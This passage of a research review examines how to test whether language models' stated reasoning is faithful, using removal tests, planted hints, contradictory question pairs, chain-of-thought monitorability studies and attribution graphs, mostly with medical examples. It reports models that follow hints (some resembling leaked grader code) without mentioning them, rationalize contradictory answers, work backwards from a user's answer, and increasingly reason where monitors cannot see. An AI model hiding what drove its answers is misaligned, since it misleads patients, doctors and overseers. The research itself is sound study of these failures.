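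Lanham and colleagues do not treat an answer's dependence on the stated reasoning as proof that the reasoning is faithful. Reasoning can affect the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. It can also happen to be accurate even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

Deleting a sentence also leaves in place whatever the model knows about its subject. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) avoids this problem by adjusting the model until it loses the content of a reasoning step. This requires access to the model's parameters, which the developers of most commercial chatbots do not provide. In the paper's experiments, the steps that mattered most were ones that people did not find plausible.

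### When several findings each suffice

A low removal score does not show that the explanation was unfaithful if each of several facts was enough on its own to produce the answer.

Suppose the model recommends same-day care whenever a message about calf pain mentions at least one of three facts: swelling on one side, a long flight or contraceptive pills. The woman's message mentions all three, and the model's explanation names all three. Deleting any one leaves the other two, so the advice doesn't change and the explanation scores 0. If the model instead required all three facts together, the same explanation would score 1. The test measures whether removing each fact alone changes the answer, so it can miss facts that the model used.

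In a worked example from Afolabi and colleagues, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Even if they had removed every mention of the infections, the silver hair and the blood cells would still point to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

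Redundant clues might explain why scores are lower on easy questions. Bolla and colleagues graded each question's difficulty by how often the six models got it right. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones, and the other models showed the same trend, though only 23 questions counted as hard. If questions are easy because they contain more clues than a model needs, correct answers would have lower removal scores even if every explanation were faithful.

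*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning steps. The core of steps sufficient to preserve the answer made up 42% of the steps on easy questions and 66% on hard ones.

MedQA has been public since 2021, so a model may have memorized the answers to these questions in training and may repeat them whichever phrase is missing. Its stated reasons would then be unfaithful. Removing one fact at a time cannot distinguish memorization from redundancy, because the answer stays the same in both cases.

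High scores can also be misleading. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. A careless deletion can leave a sentence that makes no sense, and the model may be reacting to that. The test also covers only the facts the model named, so an explanation could get a perfect score while leaving out the sister's guess.

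### When the answer varies anyway

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At zero, the chatbot almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings its answers vary more. Some answers that change after evidence is removed would therefore have changed anyway.

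The stability figures from Bolla and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many. The table restates their results as rates of change.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a named concept | Repeats that differed from the model's usual answer | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
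| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |

If a model departs from its usual answer in a share d of its runs, two runs of the same question will disagree at a rate between d and 2d. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in 73% of repeats, so two runs would disagree at least 27% of the time even with no evidence removed. Its removal score was 0.28. Chance could account for nearly all of that score and all of GLM's and MiniMax's, but not for most of the changes in MedGemma's or DeepSeek's answers.

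How much chance matters depends on the temperature used in the removal runs. Bolla and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for the ten repeats but do not state one for the removals. If they used zero for the removals, chance matters much less. Afolabi and colleagues used the default settings of each developer's interface, to match what ordinary users get. Their removal results include no repeats of the unchanged question.

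For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing something the model had called important. The comparison is a little unfair because rewording affects the whole text and may lose information. One rewording of the newborn's case described the baby as having "distinct facial features", and the answer changed from a low hormone level to a deletion on chromosome 5. Still, when rewording has as large an effect as removing a named concept, it is hard to conclude that the concept drove the answer.

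Noise could also produce the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Models tend to answer hard questions inconsistently, and those are the questions they get wrong. Their answers to such questions will often change after any edit, or with no edit at all. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower the removal score (a correlation of −0.47). They conclude that a model can repeat an answer because of a stable shortcut, but the same correlation would appear if many of the answer changes were random.

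Explanations can also mislead when a model's behaviour is consistent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models read an explanation and predict how the first model would answer an altered question. Someone who knew the first model's usual answers could have predicted far more accurately than these models did, so most of the misleading explanations concerned consistent behaviour.

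### Controls, groups and substitutions

To account for noise, the tester repeats the unchanged question as often as the shortened one and compares how often the advice changes. If it changes in 8 of 20 runs with the flight removed and in 6 of 20 runs with nothing removed, there is little reason to think the flight mattered. If it changes in none of the 20 runs with nothing removed, there is good reason to think the flight did matter. The tester can also delete a phrase that the model did not name, to see how much the answer changes when any text is missing.

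When facts may be redundant, the tester can remove them in groups. Removing the swelling, the flight and the pills together would show whether the advice depended on them at all, and removing them in pairs would show how they combine. The number of runs rises quickly, because three facts can form 7 groups, counting single facts, and five can form 31. With 20 runs for each group and 20 for the control, five facts would need 640 runs for a single question.

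Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, combined both remedies in a design that needs less computation. Two recent models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, read the protocols of 250 clinical trials, estimated the probability that each trial would finish as planned, and quoted up to five pieces of evidence. Shen deleted all the quoted passages at once and, separately, the same amount of randomly chosen text. Removing the quoted evidence shifted the estimate 1.4 times as much as removing random text for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.6-terra. For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability without any of the passages it had quoted.

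Those ratios are low, but Shen also built and tested a simple statistical predictor for comparison. It adds up weighted contributions from named concepts, so its explanations are known to be faithful. Its ratio was 2.6 on this task. On a second task, estimating how many participants a trial would have, the predictor and both language models all scored between 1.8 and 1.9. A ratio below 2 therefore does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Researchers could usefully include a predictor like this in every removal test.

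The third remedy is to replace the evidence instead of deleting it. Deleting "one calf looks bigger than the other" leaves the size of her legs unknown, and the model may assume swelling because she is worried about a clot. Replacing it with "both calves look the same size" prevents that assumption. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from hiring. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and in 100 runs it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the man's original age and skills, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

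Medical substitutions have to be realistic, and judging that takes expertise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that if a diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit, the result may have no clinical use. The size of the change also matters. Matton and colleagues doubted they could tell what should follow from raising a patient's ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, from 30 to 35, and they only removed facts from their medical questions.

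### Measuring how far each fact shifts the answers

Matton and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no criterion. They score every fact in the question on two measures, whether or not the model named it. A fact's effect is how far the model's answers shift when the fact is altered, and its mention rate is the share of the model's explanations that present it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across the facts in a question. It is near 1 if the explanations tend to mention the facts that mattered most, near 0 if there is no relation, and negative if they tend to mention the facts that mattered least.

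The effect compares the probabilities of the answers before and after the edit:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If a fact has several alternative values, the effect is the average across them. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman to seek care today in 95% of runs and to wait in 5%, and that these shares change to 80% and 20% when the flight is removed. The effect is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05), or about 0.14. The most common advice is the same in both cases, so a test with one run of each would most likely have recorded no change. This measure can therefore detect the effect of a fact that is only partly redundant.

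A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the facts in each question, sorts them into categories such as symptoms or clinical tests, and rewrites the question once for each fact, leaving that fact out. The model under test then answers every version 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. The helper also reads the explanations given for the original question and marks which facts they present as influencing the answer. For 30 MedQA questions, this came to 344 versions and 17,200 answers per model.

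Even 50 answers give a rough estimate of a probability, so the researchers pooled information across questions with a Bayesian hierarchical model. For each edit, they fitted the equation

ln[P(y) / P(y₀)] = α + βI

where y₀ is one answer chosen as a baseline, and I is 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one. α sets the odds of answer y before the edit, and β is the shift that the edit causes. The method assumes that the β values for all facts in one category come from a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. If clinical tests often shift the answers a lot, their curve is wide and large estimates stand. If a patient's age and sex rarely matter, their curve is narrow and pulls a stray large estimate back towards zero. The centre is zero because two facts of the same kind can push towards different answers.

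A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations. Within each question, the researchers rescaled the effects and the mention rates to have the same spread, so the slope of a line fitted through them equals the correlation. They assumed that the slopes for different questions scatter around a common average, which is the AI model's overall score.

On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. This ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals are wide, from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The method can return high scores when it should. All three models scored 0.95 on five questions with plain answers from a separate set about social bias. One such question asked who stayed in the car when the text said that one of two people stayed in the driver's seat.

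One medical question shows what the single score hides. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, has anorexia, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Fact | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
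|---|---|---|
| She is alert and oriented | 0.32 | 0% |
| She refuses further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| She says she is fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| She has anorexia | 0.04 | 100% |

Claude usually chose cognitive-behavioural therapy, but it chose in-patient psychiatric care more often when the words "alert and oriented" were removed. The answer can reasonably depend on those words, but a doctor reading the explanations would never learn that it did. The test that Bolla and colleagues used would not have revealed this either, because it removes only the evidence named in the explanation.

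The last row shows a weakness in the method. The patient's anorexia surely matters to her treatment, yet removing it had almost no effect. Matton and colleagues suspect that the model could still infer it from the refused meals and from what she said about her weight. When a model can infer a removed fact from related ones, the method can underestimate that fact's effect and make a faithful explanation look less faithful than it is. Substitution would help somewhat, and the researchers suggest altering related facts together in future work.

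The score is also hard to interpret when no fact has much effect. For GPT-3.5, no fact in this question had an effect above 0.04. Rescaling stretches these tiny differences to the same spread as large ones, so the model's score of −0.07 here may reflect little more than sampling error. When a question is so easy that a model always gives the same answer, the effects vary too little for a correlation to measure much.

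## Testing an explanation by planting a hint

The removal test can miss an omission such as the sister's guess. To catch one, a tester has to know beforehand of something that influenced the answer, and the simplest way to know is to put it there. The planted-hint test does this in four steps:

1. Ask the question plain and record the answer.
2. Pick an option the model did not choose. Add a cue that points to it, such as "I think the answer is B", and ask again in a new conversation.
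3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to that option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

Like the removal test, this is a black-box test.

### Following and acknowledging

The test gives two rates. In their formulas, b is the answer to the plain question, h is the hinted option, a is the answer to the hinted question, and N is the number of questions that meet the condition in brackets.

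following rate = N(b ≠ h, a = h) / N(b ≠ h)

acknowledging rate = N(b ≠ h, a = h, explanation mentions the hint) / N(b ≠ h, a = h)

The rate at which the model follows a cue shows how easily the cue sways it. Only the acknowledging rate, which is how often the explanation reports a cue that did sway the model, measures faithfulness.

The acknowledging rate should count only answers that the hint changed. Suppose a model answers 100 hinted questions and the hint changes 20 of its answers. The model mentions the hint in 5 of those 20 explanations. In 55 of the other 80, it writes something like "the user suggests B, but the findings point to C". The rate is then 60% over all 100 runs, but only 25% over the answers that changed. Including unchanged answers can also make the rate misleadingly low. A model that ignored every hint and never mentioned one would score zero over all runs, although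 the hints it left out had not affected its answers.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

Later tests of this kind follow the method that Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 thirteen sets of reasoning questions, none of them medical, and biased the prompts in one of two ways. They either made A the right answer in every worked example or had the user suggest an answer while saying they were curious what the model thought. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers then read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

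In one of the paper's examples, the model's reasons changed along with its answer. The question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Without the bias, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence is plausible. When the answer to every worked example was A, which for this question meant "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and probably belongs to American football or golf. A reader who didn't follow soccer might have accepted either explanation.

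Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, with six kinds of hint. Some were harmless, such as the user's opinion or a black square beside the right option in the worked examples. Others resembled a chance to cheat, such as what looked like leaked code from the program that would grade the answer, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

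Claude's chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens on average) than when they mentioned it (about 1,440), so lack of room does not explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on the harder science questions than on general knowledge questions.

Chen and colleagues corrected for the fact that some answers move by chance:

corrected rate = raw rate / [1 − q / ((n − 2)p)]

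Here p is the share of questions on which the answer moved to the hinted option, q is the share on which it moved to some other option, and n is the number of options per question. An answer that changes can move to n − 2 options besides the hinted one, so q/(n − 2) estimates how often an answer would move to the hinted option by chance. Suppose that on 100 questions with five options each, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 9 move elsewhere. Then about 3 of the 30 probably moved by chance. If 12 of these 30 explanations mention the hint, the raw rate is 12/30, or 40%, and the corrected rate is 12/27, or 44%.

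The correction assumes that chance changes of answer are spread evenly over the options, which is a poor assumption when the hint points to the right answer. Such a hint can only change an answer that was wrong, and a model that tries a question a second time may well get it right without using the hint. Its explanation would then be correct to leave the hint out, but the test would still count it as unfaithful. Asking each question several times without the hint, and dropping those the model sometimes gets right, removes most of this problem.

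The test also becomes less informative as models follow fewer hints. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported that the model used the planted hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. Later Claude models still follow some wrong hints. But if a model follows 3% of the hints on 200 questions, the rate at which it acknowledges them is based on only six explanations. A developer who publishes that rate should also publish the number of explanations behind it.

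### A wrong hint in a medical exam question

Afolabi and colleagues planted a blunt hint by adding a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the 100 exam questions from their removal experiment. The table shows what happened when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Gave the hinted wrong answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
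| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The last column counts all the hinted runs, including those in which the model resisted the hint. Excluding the resisted runs leaves Claude's rate at 51%. Claude followed the hint in 41 of the 51 runs that mentioned it and in 39 of the 49 that did not, so it mentioned the hint in 41 of the 80 runs in which it followed it. Claude was also no more likely to resist a hint when it wrote about it.

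When the hint was correct, none of the three models mentioned it in any explanation. This is understandable where the model would have given the same answer without the hint. But correct hints also raised Claude's score from 89 to 100, and it did not mention the hint for any of those eleven questions. Chance may account for a few of them. This is still a concern for hospitals, because patients' records often already contain a diagnosis. A model that copied that diagnosis without saying so would seem good at diagnosis until it was given a record without one.

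The zeros for ChatGPT and Gemini may be too low, because a program looked for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and would have missed an explanation that referred to "the answer provided". Afolabi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, found no disagreements, and call their rates lower bounds. They also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning and scored only those sentences, although both products can reason at length before writing them. This is reasonable because the patient reads nothing else, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those of Chen and colleagues, who read the whole chain of thought.

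How bad it is to follow such a hint is also debatable, since someone who writes "the correct answer is B" may well have the answer key. Afolabi and colleagues grant that obedience is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions, but they argue that safe clinical reasoning requires a model to appraise everything it is given. The case for mentioning the hint is equally strong whether or not the model should have followed it.

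Their other planted cue was the position of the answer, as in the early experiments. The correct option was at B in all three worked examples, and either at B or elsewhere in the test question. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned position. The lack of mentions means little, since hardly any answers moved towards B.

Oddly, though, Gemini was right 80% of the time when the correct answer was at B and 97% of the time when it was elsewhere, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Perhaps it tended to avoid a fourth B after three in a row. The researchers counted only moves towards B as position bias, so they would have missed a tendency to move away from it.

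### Seven kinds of hint

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions. They wrote 1,304 of them from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams and took the rest from a public collection. Each question came in fifteen versions, one without a hint and two for each of seven kinds of hint, with the two pointing to different options. Seven models produced about 189,000 answers.

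In some versions, the hint was an appeal to a clinical guideline, a suggestion from the user, or a claim from a doubtful source. In others, the formatting highlighted one option, the prompt's structure or the description of the scoring favoured one option, or the prompt referred to the model's earlier answer.

The study reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of questions without a hint that the model answers correctly. Anti-sycophancy is 1 minus the share of hinted runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer (sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear). Faithfulness is meant to measure whether the chain of thought acknowledges a hint that changed the answer.

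The printed formula for faithfulness averages over all hinted runs, but the researchers must have averaged only over the runs where the hint changed the answer. Under the printed formula, a model's faithfulness could never exceed the share of its answers that changed. QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, scored up to 84% on faithfulness, so it would have had to follow at least 84% of the hints, yet it resisted hints more than the average model.

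The models differ widely on this measure. GPT-4o acknowledged the hints it followed only 20% to 30% of the time, although it resisted hints better than the open models and had the highest accuracy, 82.8%. All seven models scored between 78% and 83% on accuracy, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have missed the gap between GPT-4o and QwQ-32B in acknowledging hints. OpenAI's o4-mini-high often gave no explicit reasoning, so Ji and colleagues left it out of the faithfulness scores. A developer could exploit this exclusion by releasing a product that gives no reasons and therefore can't fail the test.

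Average faithfulness also varied with the kind of hint, falling below 10% for hints in the structure of the prompt and for references to the model's earlier answer. But those references rarely changed the new answer, so their low score comes from comparatively few cases. Appeals to a guideline did the least harm on both measures.

The study's wider conclusions are less well supported. Ji and colleagues describe a universal trade-off between accuracy and safety, their name for faithfulness and anti-sycophancy combined, based on a correlation of −0.53. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in five. On the public questions, they also found a correlation of −0.72 between faithfulness and anti-sycophancy, which implies that models more easily swayed by hints acknowledged them more often. They concluded the opposite, that these models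 tend to be less faithful.

### Hints that patients and doctors give

Hints in real conversations are less explicit than "Hint: the correct answer is B". A woman with a sore calf might write that her sister thinks it might be a clot, paste in a note from yesterday's doctor that reads "probable muscle strain", or mention something she read on a forum. In a longer chat, the model's own earlier advice can also act as a hint. The user suggestions, doubtful sources and earlier answers in *MedOmni-45°* are fairly close to these, though they still point to a lettered option in an exam.

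Realistic hints are harder to interpret because many of them are evidence. A doctor who examined the leg learned things that the woman's message leaves out, so a model that ignored the doctor's note would give worse advice. A high following rate is therefore not a fault in itself. The acknowledging rate matters even more, because an explanation that omits the note makes one opinion look like two. A second doctor who reads "probable strain" in the note and "this is most likely a strain" from the chatbot might take the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation.

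A tester could write three versions of the woman's message: one with no guess, one in which her sister suspects a clot, and one in which her sister suspects a pulled muscle. Suppose the model recommends rest in 1 of 20 runs with no guess and in 9 of 20 runs with the pulled-muscle guess. About 8 of those 9 answers then came from the guess. If 2 of the explanations for those answers mention the sister, the acknowledging rate is about 2 in 8, or 25%.

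The tester could then attribute the same words to a doctor, to the sister and to a stranger online. A sensible model would give the doctor's opinion more weight, and a faithful explanation would show that it had.

### Contradictions without a hint

Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models thousands of pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Unless X and Y are equal, one answer must be yes and the other no. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with a coherent argument.

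Random variation could produce some contradictions, so the researchers asked each question repeatedly and counted a pair only when the model leaned clearly and consistently one way. They interpret the remaining contradictions as signs that the model is biased towards yes or no and then produces reasons for that answer. In some cases, it changed the facts between the two answers to support its conclusions.

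The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was far lower for stronger models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Both of these stronger models also left out most of the planted hints they followed. The two results are compatible, because a model may seldom rationalize on plain factual comparisons and still fail to mention cues when they are present, and patients' messages contain many of them.

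The method is easy to apply to health questions. A tester could ask whether the woman's symptoms are more likely to come from a clot than from a strain, then ask whether a strain is more likely than a clot. If the system said yes both times, its explanation for at least one answer would be a justification of something the symptoms didn't determine.

### Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

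These experiments are central to a dispute about what a chain of thought is good for. Barez, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works, and they object that researchers often treat it as such an account. The first version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), found this in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars.

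Few critics of these experiments deny the results. The informal essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that chains of thought do not always reflect how a model solved a problem, but objects to people distrusting them in general, as if they were worthless.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the planted-hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be faithful, because omitting something is different from misreporting it. The hint may have changed what the model wrote, which may then have produced the answer. The paper's experiments used the prefix "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model had not chosen, and counted only the answers that switched.

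The critics are right that omitting a hint does not make every written step false. In the calf-pain case, suppose the sister suspects a pulled muscle. The model writes that walking through airports with luggage often strains a calf, and it recommends rest because of that sentence. The chain of thought is accurate about this last stage, but it doesn't explain why the model brought up luggage. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, an explanation has to include any factor that made an important difference, and the hint did because it reversed the advice. For a doctor who wants to know what the model will tell the next patient, the hint's influence matters more than the accuracy of the last stage.

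Another reply concerns the tasks used in the experiments. In a LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one reader pointed out that noticing an easy hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model can do it without writing anything down. The reader had more hope for reasoning that is too long and difficult for the model to do without writing it down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical basis for that hope. A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only through a token that the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, where someone can read it. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning out of habit, which further training could change.

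METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as the model's story about itself. It argues that full faithfulness in every situation is a very demanding standard that most safety analyses may not need to meet.

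METR's standard is whether a monitor that reads the whole chain of thought could work out that the model used a clue. That suits METR's purpose, which is to catch a model doing something harmful. But the woman with the sore calf usually sees only a summary or a few sentences after the advice, and she isn't looking for clues.

The reassuring results also don't carry over well to her question, because a model can be swayed by "my sister thinks it's a pulled muscle" without a scratchpad, just as it can by "the answer is B". They apply better to problems the model can't solve without writing out its working, which may include calculating a child's dose from weight, kidney function and two interacting drugs. So the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and for short health advice the evidence favours Barez and colleagues.

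### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Fewer and fewer problems force a model to write down its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two things that make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written steps, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Later training with rewards, and training on text from other models, could increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

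The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The architectural changes affect the argument from layers. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can perform more dependent steps before writing anything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra works this way, and calls on all leading developers to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. That figure would help the buyer of a health product judge which of the product's answers still depend on the steps it shows. A dose calculation that needed written steps with one model may not need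 them with the next, so the buyer would have to run the test again.

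## Checking an explanation against the model's internal activity

As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, testers have more need to examine the models' internal computation. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Black-box tests don't examine activations, so they can show that the sister's guess affected the answer but not how the model used it. A tester who can read the activations can look for a concept that appears in neither the message nor the answer, and can suppress that concept without changing the woman's message.

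### Scores for single words

Before chatbots, the usual way to explain a prediction was to score how much each part of the input contributed to it. LIME (2016) makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, records the prediction for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. SHAP (2017) takes its formula from game theory. It adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each part the average change it makes:

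score of part i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of parts added before i, and v(S) is the output when the model has only those parts.

The imagined model from earlier recommends same-day care if a message about calf pain mentions swelling, a flight or contraceptive pills. Let v be 1 for same-day care and 0 otherwise. Whichever fact is added first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each fact comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a SHAP score of 1/3. Removing the facts one at a time gave the same explanation a score of 0, so SHAP handles redundant facts better.

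Both methods suit a program that outputs a single number, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. With 200 tokens in the message and 300 in the answer, scoring every input token against every output token gives 60,000 scores, too many for a doctor to read. Each output token also depends on the tokens the model has already written. A method might attribute much of the probability of "today" to the word "clot", which the model wrote one sentence earlier, without explaining why it wrote "clot".

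An exact SHAP calculation would need 2²⁰⁰ versions of the message, so programs sample a few, many of them garbled in a way no patient would write. Even a reliable score for "flight" would not show whether the model connected the flight with clots or with carrying luggage.

### A diagnosis the prompt never mentioned

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where most of them work. Single neurons in such models often seem to respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' activity with 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often represents one concept, and only a few features are active at a time. The researchers labelled features by reading the passages that activated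 them most.

For a given prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, which traces how the active features raise or lower one another's activity and affect the next token. Because the graph describes the second network, not the original model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing features in the original.

One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom the doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

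The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", yet features that respond most strongly to that word were active. In the graph, the features for the patient's pregnancy and symptoms fed the preeclampsia features, which fed features for the symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active.

When the researchers suppressed the model's preeclampsia features, the features for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off. The model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative disorders. A removal test could not have isolated the effect of the diagnosis, because the prompt contained no diagnosis to delete.

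The model then wrote that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia, and the experiment supports that explanation. The graph also shows that pregnancy, followed by blood pressure, contributed far more than the other findings, which a doctor would want to know and the phrase "this presentation" leaves out. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a graph can justify local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, but that broader trust needs a different kind of evidence.

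Another of the paper's medical cases is less conclusive. A 45-year-old man has fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model would ask him about chest pain. It explained that chest pain could mean a heart attack or something similar and would make the case more urgent. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness contributed to the features for heart failure, but the listed symptoms contributed at most weakly to the features for acute coronary disease. Even with the best available method, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced the answer, so the model's stated reason may or may not be faithful.

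### Working backwards from the user's answer

The paper also contains a chain of thought that misreports the model's computation. A user asks for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and says they got 4 by hand. The model has no calculator. It writes that the cosine is about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, which seems to confirm the user's result. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the user's 4, choosing a cosine that would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

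A black-box test could have shown that this planted hint changed the answer, but the graph shows where the hint entered. A reader who checked only the multiplication would have found no error, because the hint had determined the step before it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. Attention moves information between words, so a graph might show that the sister's guess affected the advice without showing why the model drew on it. Each graph explains only one token, so for a long answer someone still has to pick the word that determines the advice.

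With 30 million features to choose from, a researcher may also find a convincing explanation by luck. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where feature methods, and even some causal analyses, give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. A check on a health chatbot therefore needs controls, just as a removal test does.

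### Medical concepts in open models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used several controls in their study of eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 8,617 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had sorted by diagnosis. They grouped the diagnoses into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, and looked for features that distinguished each category from the rest. In the Qwen models, only two or three of the ten best features for a category responded to the bare name of a disease, while the others responded to the description of a case but not to the name alone.

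The researchers tested whether the models used these concepts by having them choose each summary's category while strengthening the internal pattern for the right one. They repeated the test with random patterns of equal strength and with the pattern for a wrong category. The table shows the changes for five of the models, in percentage points.

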